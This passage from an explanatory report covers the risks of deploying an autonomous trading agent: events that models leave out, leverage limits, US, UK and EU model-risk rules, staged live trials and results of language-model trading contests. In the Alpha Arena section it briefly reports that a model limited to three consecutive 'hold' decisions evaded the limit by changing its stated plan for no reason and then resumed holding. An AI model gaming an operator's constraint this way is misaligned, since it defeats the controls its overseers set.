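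One objection to these experiments is that their designers chose the changes. Kejriwal and Thomas used a library of about 45 to 50 changes, occasionally released samples to the teams, and trusted the teams not to exploit cues in the software. The agents and their builders didn't know about the changes being tested, but the evaluators knew them all and had made sure that the game still worked. No experiment can include an event that nobody has thought of, so hidden changes are probably the best test available. The experiments are good evidence that an agent can spot a changed rule when the change produces a visible result.

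Results from Monopoly experiments are weaker evidence about whether an agent can survive an event its model leaves out than about whether it can adapt to one. An agent that goes bankrupt after a change gets fresh cash for the next game, where it can profit from what it learned about the change.

### Oil below zero

Anyone who holds a futures contract for West Texas Intermediate (WTI) oil when it expires must take delivery of 1,000 barrels at Cushing, Oklahoma. In April 2020 the pandemic had cut demand for oil, and the storage tanks at Cushing were nearly full. On 20 April, a day before the May contract expired, its price opened at $17.73 a barrel and settled at −$37.63, according to the CFTC's *Interim Staff Report* (2020). WTI futures had never traded below zero before that day, having launched in 1983. A trader who bought one contract at the opening price and held it to settlement lost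 $55,360, more than three times the contract's value at the opening price.

Many price models can't represent a negative price. If a simulator multiplies yesterday's price by e^r, where r is a random return, the price stays positive whatever r is. Common formulas for pricing options fail too, because they use the logarithm of the price, and a negative number doesn't have one.

The CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021) describes similar problems with the software at Interactive Brokers, a large US broker. Its price feed rejected the negative prices as errors. Customers couldn't see them or enter orders to sell, and the system that checked their collateral overvalued their accounts.

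Another flaw was harder to spot. For one type of contract, the software capped the required deposit at the contract's full value. This is sensible if the price can't go below zero, because the buyer can't lose more than the contract's value. But the deposit approached zero along with the price, so customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the normal deposit of $8,462.50 would have allowed. Customers lost over $82.57 million, which the broker repaid.

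The exchange's owner, CME, had announced on 8 April that it had a tested plan for negative prices (CME Clearing, 2020). A week later, in *Testing opportunities in CME's “New Release” environment for negative prices and strikes* (2020), CME Clearing warned that oil futures could trade below zero and invited firms to test their software. CME already handled negative prices in other products, such as contracts on the difference between two oil prices. Natural gas in Texas and electricity in Europe had also traded below zero in 2019.

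Interactive Brokers also knew that oil prices could go negative and had started testing changes to its software, but it hadn't finished. So the program didn't account for an event that the people running it knew was possible. CME didn't switch to an option model that accepts negative prices until 22 April, according to CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020).

No one appears to have known the day or the size of the fall in advance. Its cause remained unclear afterwards, and Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, criticised his own agency's staff for failing to determine it.

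### When exchanges closed winning positions

Perpetual futures let traders bet on the price of a cryptocurrency without an expiry date, and some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 times. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) explains what happens if losses exceed the traders' deposits. For example, a trader deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 of futures. The exchange plans to close the position if the price falls 9%, when $100 of the deposit would remain. But if the price jumps straight to 12% below its starting point, the position loses $1,200, which is $200 more than the deposit.

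Traders on the other side of the bet have won that $200. Normally an insurance fund covers the shortfall. If the fund runs out, the exchange forcibly closes some winning positions, which is called automatic deleveraging. Most exchanges rank winning positions by profit multiplied by leverage. A position with a 20% profit and leverage of 5 scores 100, so the exchange closes it before one with a 30% profit and leverage of 2, which scores 60. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* states that the exchange closes winning positions at its previous reference price.

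On 10 October 2025, crypto prices crashed, and several exchanges used these rules at once. Chitra reports that Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) gives a similar total, $2.05 billion. Binance, a larger exchange, also closed winning positions, but *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that outsiders can't fully audit its individual decisions.

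A winner whose position is closed keeps the profit but may lose half of a hedge. If an agent owns a million dollars of one coin and has sold short a million dollars of a similar one, a fall in both hardly affects it. If the exchange closes the short position, a 10% fall in the coin the agent still owns costs it 100,000 dollars. Seward & Kissel's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's note on the crash, warns that losing one side of a hedge can lead to the liquidation of much of the remaining portfolio.

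Estimates of the overall cost differ. Chitra, who works for the crypto risk company Gauntlet, calculates that Hyperliquid took 45 to 52 million dollars more from winning traders than it needed to. According to an article that MEXC reposted, the exchange's founder, Jeff Yan, replied that the closures had earned users hundreds of millions overall by ending their short positions at good prices. Both may be right, because Chitra compares the closures with the smallest cut that would have covered the shortfall, while Yan seems to compare them with later prices.

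The possibility of automatic deleveraging was also public knowledge. The exchange Huobi introduced it in 2015, and Chitra counts dozens of uses since 2018. Binance's *What Is Auto-Deleveraging (ADL) and How Does It Work?* (2019) told customers that the exchange couldn't fully avoid it, and Binance updated that page a month before the crash. BitMEX, another exchange, shows traders their place in the queue. Traders couldn't know when the insurance funds would run out. But an agent trained on replayed prices would not have learned that the rule existed, because in a replay its positions change only when it trades.

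### Finding exceptions that somebody already knows

The firm trades shares, whose prices can't fall below zero, and it doesn't use crypto exchanges. Its simulator still treats several things as impossible that have already happened or that its own contracts allow:

| What the simulator assumes | Known exception |
|---|---|
| Positions change only when the agent trades | The lender of shorted shares can demand them back |
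| A completed trade is final | US exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the Flash Crash of May 2010 |
| The agent can short any share on its list | In September 2008 the SEC temporarily banned short sales of about 800 financial companies |
| The exchange opens every scheduled day | US stock exchanges closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 |

The firm should list every such assumption in its code, then look for exceptions in contracts, exchange notices and market history. This takes perhaps a few weeks and lets the simulator include some events that the firm would otherwise have missed. The firm should also feed "impossible" values, such as a negative price or a position that vanishes overnight, into a test copy of its trading software. That test would probably have exposed both flaws at Interactive Brokers.

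### Defences against the rest

Some events won't appear in any document. A novelty alarm, like the ones used in Monopoly, compares predictions with results and can catch a new rule quickly, but usually only after the rule has affected the firm. The price feed at Interactive Brokers detected something unusual on 20 April but then discarded the correct prices, so an alarm should alert a person and keep the unusual data.

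The firm could also stop trading when an input leaves the range of the training data. If the agent has 100 independent inputs, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaving its range on an ordinary day, this rule would cause about 2.5 false alarms a year, which is tolerable. Stopping prevents new trades based on little more than a guess, but it doesn't protect the positions the firm already holds. The range check also misses new combinations of values that are each within their usual range. LTCM's trades failed in 1998 mostly because many price gaps widened together, and a separate check on each gap could have missed the early stages.

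**Worst-case optimisation** has the limit already described for robust training: it guards only against states that the simulator contains.

Spare capital and limits that need no forecast are the most useful defences against events the model leaves out, because they work whatever the cause, as long as the size of the position limits the loss. Interactive Brokers didn't let customers hold the main oil contract close to expiry, so none of them had a position in it when its price went negative. The customers who lost money held related cash-settled contracts, which the rule didn't cover, and the broker has since added a similar rule for those.

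The firm especially needs a limit on each short position, because a share price has no ceiling. If a shorted share rises tenfold, the firm loses nine times the original position. With 500,000 dollars in each company, that is 4.5 million dollars, or 9% of the firm's capital. The firm would survive that loss even if it had not foreseen why the share might rise. Limits can also rest on hidden assumptions, as the broker's deposit cap did, so someone should check what would make each one fail.

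### Leverage of 2, 5 and 20

The most important limit is on total leverage. If prices move against the firm's positions by an average fraction g before it can trade, the share of its capital that remains is

1 − L · g

where L is its leverage. The firm is ruined when g reaches 1/L, which is 50% at leverage of 2, 20% at leverage of 5 and 5% at leverage of 20. The table shows what would be left of its 50 million dollars, in millions. A negative number is a debt to its lenders.

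| Leverage | Positions | After a 5% loss | After a 20% loss | After a 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 47.5 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 250 | 37.5 | 0 | −75 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0 | −150 | −450 |

Lenders would normally force the firm to sell before its capital reached zero, but a sudden gap gives nobody time to sell.

The agent's logarithmic reward would favour leverage as high as 20. If m is the average yearly return above the risk-free rate at leverage of 1, and v is the volatility, then leverage of L adds about Lm − L²v²/2 to yearly growth, before borrowing costs and market impact. This is highest at L = m/v². With the backtest's return of 20% and volatility of 10%, the best leverage is 0.20/0.01 = 20. With the more plausible Sharpe ratio of 0.9 at the same volatility, it is 9.

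The formula assumes that prices move in small steps. A 5% loss is about eight times the firm's typical daily swing, and a bell curve gives it less than one chance in 100 trillion on any given day. If the recorded prices also contain no such day, the agent has no reason to avoid leverage of 20.

If the firm adds a 20% gap to the model, with a 1% chance each year, the best leverage on the backtest's figures drops from 20 to 4.93. If the chance is only 0.1%, the best leverage is 4.99. At a leverage of 5, the gap would wipe out all the capital, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the agent stays below that level however small the chance. The best leverage therefore depends much more on whether the model includes the gap, and how large the gap is, than on its probability.

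Even then, the agent would use far too much leverage. At leverage of 4.93, the gap would leave the firm with about 1.3% of its capital, or roughly 660,000 dollars. The firm should therefore set the leverage limit itself, by choosing a gap to prepare for and the largest loss it would accept from it. To keep half its capital, the firm can have leverage of at most 1 for a 50% gap, or 2.5 for a 20% gap.

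A 20% loss on both long and short positions would be extraordinary, because a fall in the whole market hurts long positions and helps short ones. But a firm loses that protection if its lenders recall the shares it has sold short. If this happened just before a fall of about 20%, like the S&P 500's on 19 October 1987, a firm with leverage of 5, split equally between long and short, would lose half its capital.

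This firm also gives up less profit by keeping leverage low than the growth formula implies. Because its own trades move prices, its total expected profit would peak when its positions reached roughly 90 million dollars, or leverage of 1.8. Larger positions would lower its expected profit and raise its risk of ruin.

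## Independent review under model-risk guidance

So far, the people who built the agent have also done most of the checking, and they want it to trade. The firm now needs a reviewer who gains nothing from approving it. US bank regulators published a procedure for such reviews in 2011 and replaced it in 2026. Both versions were written for banks and don't cover hedge funds or independent trading firms like this one. The firm can still choose to follow the procedure, and a bank that wanted to run the same agent would have to decide whether the procedure applied.

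### What regulators asked for in 2011

On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. It defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs can be judgements, but the output has to be quantitative.

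The regulators identified two main sources of model risk. A model can contain errors, or people can use a sound model for something it wasn't designed to do. Banks sometimes misuse a model this way by accident, because the market changes while the model stays the same.

The regulators' main remedy was effective challenge, which depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers should have no stake in the result, understand both the mathematics and the business, and have enough authority to get a model changed. Past reviews that led to changes can demonstrate this influence. The regulators also warned that a model's users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

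Validation had three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers examine the design, data and assumptions, and test how the output responds when they change the inputs.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** staff check that the model still works as intended, that its data and code are correct, and that its results are reasonable compared with those of other models.
- **Outcomes analysis:** reviewers compare the model's estimates with what actually happened, including in periods that the developers didn't use.

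If reviewers found serious defects, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use or restrict it tightly until someone fixed them. It also had to review every model at least once a year.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty risk model nine months after this guidance was issued. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits, held a portfolio of credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. Other traders called the man who placed the trades the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

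The office measured its risk by value-at-risk (VaR), the daily loss that its portfolio should exceed on only one day in 20. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days in a row. The bank temporarily raised the limit, and on 30 January its Model Review Group approved a new VaR model that the office had developed. The office's VaR dropped from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions hadn't shrunk. The portfolio's net face value then grew to $157 billion by the end of March, about three times its size at the start of the year.

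The *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) explains how the model passed review. The model's developer had never built a VaR model, and staff ran it by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. The reviewers recognised that this process was prone to error but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, and nobody followed up. The reviewers also required only limited backtesting, and they may have hurried because the office was pressing for approval.

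To calculate the relative change in a rate, one spreadsheet mistakenly divided the change by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, it would give 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The task force thought this error had probably halved the measured volatility.

Comparing the model with daily profits and losses would probably have exposed such an error within two months. If returns follow a bell curve, losses exceed a VaR half the correct size on about 21% of days instead of 5%. Suppose a reviewer rejects a model if losses exceed its VaR on at least six of 40 trading days. This test rejects a correct model 1.4% of the time and one with half the correct VaR 86% of the time.

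The model didn't choose the trades, and a correct figure might not have stopped them. According to the Senate report, the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and managers let the portfolio keep growing for much of that time. But the new model ended the one breach that had affected the whole bank.

The 2011 guidance covered most of these weaknesses. It singled out spreadsheets as especially prone to model risk and recommended several kinds of test for each model. JPMorgan's review group had recorded some of the defects but let the office use the model before fixing them.

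### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and all three parts of validation. These are the main differences:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All sizes, with simpler procedures for simpler banks | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets, plus smaller ones with significant model risk |
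| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that fits the description above | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic is out |
| Rule-based software | No specific exclusion | Excluded if it is deterministic and no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it |
| AI | Not mentioned | Generative and agentic AI excluded; other AI models covered |
| Amount of review | Matched to the model's complexity and importance, but at least yearly | Matched to risk, with no fixed interval |
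| Departing from the guidance | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | Brings no supervisory criticism by itself |

The last row is a smaller legal change than it appears, because rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already barred them from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice.

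The risk-based approach could make more difference. A bank now rates each model's materiality, which depends on how the bank uses the model and how much relies on its output. The firm's agent controls all 50 million dollars of the firm's capital, so it is material by any standard. At a bank with 300 billion dollars of assets, the agent would control less than 0.02% of them, and the bank might reasonably do little more than list it and watch for signs that it was becoming important.

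The agencies also promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the request doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

Even so, examiners were asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September an umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published a set of questions and risk tiers for examiners.

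On 4 November, in *Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC announced a framework for its own examiners. The title is the US administration's new name for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and its list of uses includes market activities. Examiners can rate a system by the harm it could do, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. However, the framework creates no new requirements for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

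### Whether the guidance covers a trading agent

SR 26-2 covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, but it doesn't define "agentic".

A bank could argue that the firm's agent is an ordinary model. Such agents often contain a neural network that estimates the value of each situation, and the policy's output, such as how many dollars of a share to hold, is also a number. The exclusion for rule-based software doesn't fit well because, although a frozen policy may always respond the same way to the same inputs, it learned those responses from data by a statistical method. People also mostly use "agentic AI" for systems built on language models, and traders were using reinforcement learning before the term became common.

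The trading agent observes the market, chooses an action and sends orders without human approval. The OCC's framework warns, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. If the framework counts such a simple program as an agent, a trained trading policy probably qualifies too.

The policy seems to count as a model under the 2011 guidance, which includes models that banks use to analyse business strategies. A stricter argument, that it isn't a model because it produces actions instead of estimates, seems too literal. The difference does create a real problem for outcomes analysis, because a later price can't prove an order to buy right or wrong the way it can for a forecast that a share will rise by 0.4%.

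Since the OCC published its framework, it seems most natural to classify the whole system as agentic, so SR 26-2 probably doesn't cover it as a whole. A bank could treat the system's forecasts as a model and its order placement as an agent. Both parts could then pass separate reviews and still lose money together because of adverse selection.

The label shouldn't matter much in practice, because the agencies still expect banks to find suitable controls for systems the guidance leaves out, and supervisors can act against unsafe practices under any of these readings.

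### Reviewing the firm's agent

The firm could hire an outside reviewer for a fixed fee, whatever the decision, and let that person block the launch. The reviewer would first ask for a written statement of the agent's purpose, which here would be to trade $50 million of shares in large US companies at leverage of 1, holding positions for about five days.

To assess conceptual soundness, the reviewer would ask for the evidence behind each assumption in the simulator and the results of all 1,000 versions of the agent. A neural network has little theory to inspect, so SR 26-2 allows reviewers to use other methods, such as comparing it with other models. A good comparison is the simple strategy Khandani and Lo tested, which buys the previous day's losers and shorts its winners. If the agent earns no more than that strategy after costs, the firm should probably use the simple strategy, which is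 much easier to check.

The 2011 guidance recommends changing several inputs at once. At the more plausible Sharpe ratio of 0.9, the firm gains about $9.4 million a year before costs and $4.4 million after them. If trades cost 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the profit falls to $1.9 million. If imitators instead take a fifth of the gain before costs, it falls to $2.5 million. The firm could tolerate either change alone, but testing both at once would show that together they leave almost no profit.

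The reviewer should also change recent prices by one cent and check whether the agent's positions change much. An agent is unstable if a one-cent change makes it switch from owning $500,000 of a stock to shorting the same amount. Each switch would also cost the firm about $1,000.

**Outcomes analysis.** The agent outputs actions, so the reviewer needs separate forecasts to test. The firm could record each trade's expected cost and five-day gain before placing it, and calculate the portfolio's VaR every evening. With a typical daily swing of 315,000 dollars, VaR is about 520,000 dollars, and the portfolio should lose more than that on 12 or 13 days a year. If the VaR figure is correct, there is only about a 3% chance of 20 or more such days in a year, so that many would be good evidence that the firm is underestimating its risk, though a year of profits would be much weaker evidence of skill.

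As part of ongoing monitoring, the reviewer would check that the policy now trading is the exact version that passed the tests, that its data are correct and that the firm logs every code change. Retraining produces a new policy, which needs its own review.

The firm should also record every order that a person blocks or changes, and what the original order would have earned. The 2011 guidance treats frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, as a sign that a model needs revision. A fixed yearly review is less useful for this agent, because the CUSUM test takes well over a year on average to detect that the agent has stopped working. The firm should instead review the agent after events such as a rise in trading costs or a change in exchange rules.

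If the agent does well, somebody will want to use it beyond its original purpose, to trade other shares. Suppose the firm extends it to smaller companies whose shares each trade 20 million dollars a day. An order for 500,000 dollars would be 2.5% of that volume, and by the square-root law it would move the price by about 0.32%. The agent's edge is about 0.19% per trade, so the average trade would lose money even if the agent predicted these shares as well as the large ones. SR 26-2 recommends considering extra analysis and a review of existing controls before such an extension.

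Moving the agent from the simulator to the real market is arguably also a new use, which more backtests can't validate. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that lacks the data to validate a model fully should document the gap and add other controls. This firm's reviewer could reasonably approve a small live trial under strict limits, but not the full 50 million dollars.

### Arguments over the revision

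The best argument for SR 26-2 is that reviewers have limited time. If a bank has 1,000 models and spends two weeks a year reviewing each, it needs about 40 full-time reviewers, many of whom will be checking models that could do little harm. Under SR 26-2, reviewers can concentrate on the important models. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate their models every year.

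There is also a case for waiting to write detailed rules on AI. Stanley (2026) notes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology changes so fast, but he argues that banks still have to deal with the risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools they can use.

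Critics object that the exclusion leaves banks without guidance where they may need it most. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers have to work out many of the problems of agentic AI by themselves. According to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies.

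In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee cited AI risks in asking regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Regulators also seem more concerned than they were in April. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who described growing efforts to contain the risks.

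Banks assign materiality ratings to their own models, and a trading desk benefits from a low rating because low-rated models get less review. Ratings can also go out of date quickly. JPMorgan's credit portfolio tripled between December 2011 and March 2012, which would have made a rating based on its December size badly wrong.

The London Whale case supports both sides to some extent. The faulty model passed while the stricter guidance was in force, so restoring the old text wouldn't be enough. But it also shows how easily a bank can approve a model despite known defects, which is a reason to keep outside pressure on banks. Dropping the yearly review seems sensible, at least for models whose yearly results are mostly noise. Excluding agentic AI with no replacement ready seems like a mistake. The OCC filled part of that gap more than six months later, but only with advice to its own examiners.

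### British and European rules

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, defines models more broadly. Under its definition, a model's output can be qualitative, so an instruction to buy could count as one. The regulator also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based algorithms that have a material effect on decisions, even if they aren't models. A senior manager has to take responsibility for the whole system. The principles apply to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

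The EU regulates trading algorithms directly, through Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589. The regulation covers investment firms whose computers decide details of orders, such as timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement, whether or not an order counts as an estimate. Before using an algorithm or substantially updating it, a firm must test that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, follows the trading venue's rules and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must also validate its systems every year, and in one of the stress tests the systems must handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months.

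The EU tests mainly protect the market from the algorithm, and they are better than the US procedure at catching an agent that floods an exchange with orders. They don't require evidence that an agent's strategy is profitable, so an agent could pass all of them and still lose money. The US procedure is better suited to finding out whether the firm should trust its agent's forecasts, so the firm would benefit from doing both.

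The American and British bank guidance does not cover hedge funds, though the EU rules can apply to a fund that is a direct member of an EU exchange. This firm trades US shares through a broker, so the main legal checks on its individual orders are those the broker must carry out under the SEC's market-access rule.

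## Running a live trial, setting limits and switching the agent off

The reviewer has approved a small live trial, not the full 50 million dollars. The trial can show within weeks whether the software works and what trades actually cost, but it would take years to show whether the agent has any skill. The firm therefore has to set limits that would protect it even if the agent has none.

### From live prices to real positions

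In the first stage, the agent receives live prices and the firm records the orders the agent would have sent. Future data isn't available yet, so this stage exposes any backtest that relied on it. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tests a rule that buys a share for a day after good company news and sells it short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date. It lost 0.07% when Wang released each headline only at its time of publication and traded at the next opening price. The difference came from 178 headlines that had appeared after the market closed.

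The firm's simulator may have a similar flaw, because it fills every order at a recorded closing price. If the agent also uses that price to choose its orders, it is trading on information that would not be available until after the close.

Every night, the firm should run the day's recorded data through the simulator and compare the agent's choices there with those it made live. The policy is frozen, so any difference points to a fault in the data or the software. A month of these checks is probably enough.

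Simulated orders can't show whether real ones would fill. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two groups of trading agents that their own laboratory built. One group consists mostly of paper accounts. The program that runs these accounts fills every order at the current price, ignores the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other, and closes failing positions later than the real exchange would. All three simplifications can make an agent look better than it is.

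In the second stage, the firm trades $500,000 of real money, about $5,000 in each of 100 companies. It now learns about spreads, rejected orders and shares that nobody will lend. If the cost of single orders varies with a standard deviation of 0.2%, the average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.02%, which is small enough to tell a cost of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. At about 40 orders a day, the firm could have a first estimate of its average cost within a week.

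Adverse selection takes longer to measure. If half the orders fill, detecting an effect of 0.05% by comparing price changes over the five days after filled and unfilled orders would take over 100,000 orders, because share prices move so much in that time. Comparing changes over one hour would take about 4,100 orders, or five months of trading. The one-hour comparison is more practical, but it misses the effect of bad news that reaches the market later.

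The third stage is gradual growth, which is the only way to measure the agent's market impact. The table uses the square-root law with the cautious constant of 1.5:

| Total positions | Order per company | Impact per trade | Typical daily gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $5,000 | 0.009% | $3,150 |
| $5 million | $50,000 | 0.03% | $31,500 |
| $25 million | $250,000 | 0.07% | $157,500 |
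| $50 million | $500,000 | 0.09% | $315,000 |

With three months of orders, the delay experiment described earlier has a standard error of about 0.03%, so it could just detect the impact at $25 million but not at the first two sizes. The firm should stay at $25 million for at least three months before it doubles its positions again. No stage shows what happens when others copy the strategy or everyone sells at once.

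### How long a trial has to run

A 17-day trial in a market that trades every day gives the yearly Sharpe ratio a standard error of √(365/17), or about 4.6, by the same 1/√T rule as for the backtest. An agent with a true ratio of 2.0 would lose money in a third of such trials, and an agent with no skill would make money in half of them.

After a year of trading, a measured ratio of 2.0 is two standard errors above zero, but an agent whose true ratio is 2.0 would pass that test only half the time. At the more plausible ratio of 0.9, the firm would need about five years to reach the same threshold, and the market may well have changed by then.

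Before each increase, the firm can wait until measured costs match the estimates, every difference between intended and actual orders has an explanation, and somebody has tested the off switch, but it can't sensibly wait for proof of skill.

### Language models trading in live markets

The best-known public trials of autonomous traders use language models that were not trained to trade in closed games. Their results are therefore not evidence about how well game training transfers to markets, but they do show what a live trial can reveal.

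The startup Nof1 ran the first season of its contest, Alpha Arena, from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the design. Six models with the same instructions each received $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model recent prices, technical indicators and its account balance, but no news. The model replied with an order and a plan for closing the position.

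Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that Qwen gained $2,232 and DeepSeek $489, while Claude lost $3,081, Grok $4,531, Gemini $5,671 and GPT-5 $6,267. Together, the six models lost 28% of their money. These figures match the results the organisers announced, as reported in Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. Other published standings differ. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists balances from Nof1's founder that put GPT-5's loss at 59%. In every version, only Qwen and DeepSeek made money.

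High leverage made the results swing widely. In one snapshot that Nof1 published, Claude held positions worth about $91,000 on $12,296 of capital, a leverage of 7.4. Fees also reduced returns, and Qwen paid $1,654 in 17 days, or about 17% of its starting money. But Gemini's fees of $1,331 were less than a quarter of its loss, so most of that loss came from the trades themselves.

The trial also exposed practical faults that a table of returns would not show. Early instructions listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order despite being told the order. In another test, Nof1 limited a model to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model got around the limit by changing its stated plan for no real reason, then went back to holding.

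Season 1.5 began in November 2025 and used tokens that follow the prices of US technology shares. Eight models each traded $10,000 in four contests. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes a baseline contest, one with strict loss limits, one where models could see their rivals' standings, and one that allowed maximum leverage. ThinkAdvisor reported that the models lost about a third of the money over two weeks and that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit.

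If each account had an independent 50% chance of a profit, six or fewer winners would occur about once in 3,700 tries. The accounts traded the same few shares in the same two weeks, so their results were far from independent. Still, the result fits unskilled traders paying fees much better than it fits skilled ones.

Other tests are longer or larger, but not always more realistic:

- **Hong Kong, 2026.** HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models that traded currencies, precious metals and a share index for six weeks, each with $100,000. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek. The school calls this live trading on live prices but doesn't state whether the orders reached a real market. Its announcement also names Qwen as the best performer in one place and Kimi in another.
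- **LiveTradeBench.** Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, gave 21 models live prices and news for 50 days. The models divided pretend money among US shares or bets on a prediction market. Models that people rated highly as chatbots did not trade better. The accounting formula charges no fee and assumes that trades never move prices.
- **Agent Market Arena.** Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, compared four agent designs, each running on several language models. The design mattered more than the model. Most of the agents struggled to beat simply buying and holding, according to AI Street, which interviewed two of the people behind the test.
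- **DX Terminal Pro.** In the real-money group that Barton and colleagues studied, 3,505 accounts traded 12 very speculative crypto tokens for 21 days. Only 16.2% of them made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. Each trade cost 2.3%, so about 15 complete purchases and sales of everything in an account would have halved it through fees alone.

According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. The first result means little, because at least one of eight traders flipping coins would make money 99.6% of the time. The median result is better evidence, though many of the contests overlapped in time and used similar models.

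The next table shows how little each of the main tests could reveal about skill:

| Test | Length | Real money | Standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 17 days | Yes | 4.6 |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | 2 weeks | Yes | 5.1 |
| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days | Yes | 4.2 |
| Hong Kong test | 6 weeks | Not stated | 2.9 |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days | No | 2.2 |

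### Random traders and newer models

Comparing an agent with random traders is a simple way to judge a short record. Halfway through the first Alpha Arena season, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated random traders with similar leverage and trading frequency. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had done by then. Among six independent traders of this kind, there was a 47% chance that at least one would have matched it. A week later, most of the two models' profits had disappeared.

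Newer models haven't clearly done better. Wang tested six, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in 91 runs on US shares. These were backtests, but the program released each headline only when the simulation reached its original publication time. No run had a statistically significant gain after allowing for the returns of the overall market and common trading styles. Wang also replaced the share in each decision with a random one from the same industry. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with the 50th expected from an agent without skill.

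Two runs of the same model on the same period, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst of the six models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a contest that runs each model once can easily rank them wrongly. None of the six was among the largest commercial models, which could conceivably do better.

Barton and colleagues included a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, when they replayed 416 recorded situations from their own trading system. Its decisions were statistically indistinguishable from those of two much cheaper Qwen models. It changed its choice in only 35% of repeated situations, compared with 90–95% for the Qwen models, but this consistency didn't earn it anything. The recordings covered only seven days, too short a period to rule out a modest advantage.

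In the paper-trading group, which ran from June to August 2026, 41% of completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a matched sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The group would have lost money even without fees.

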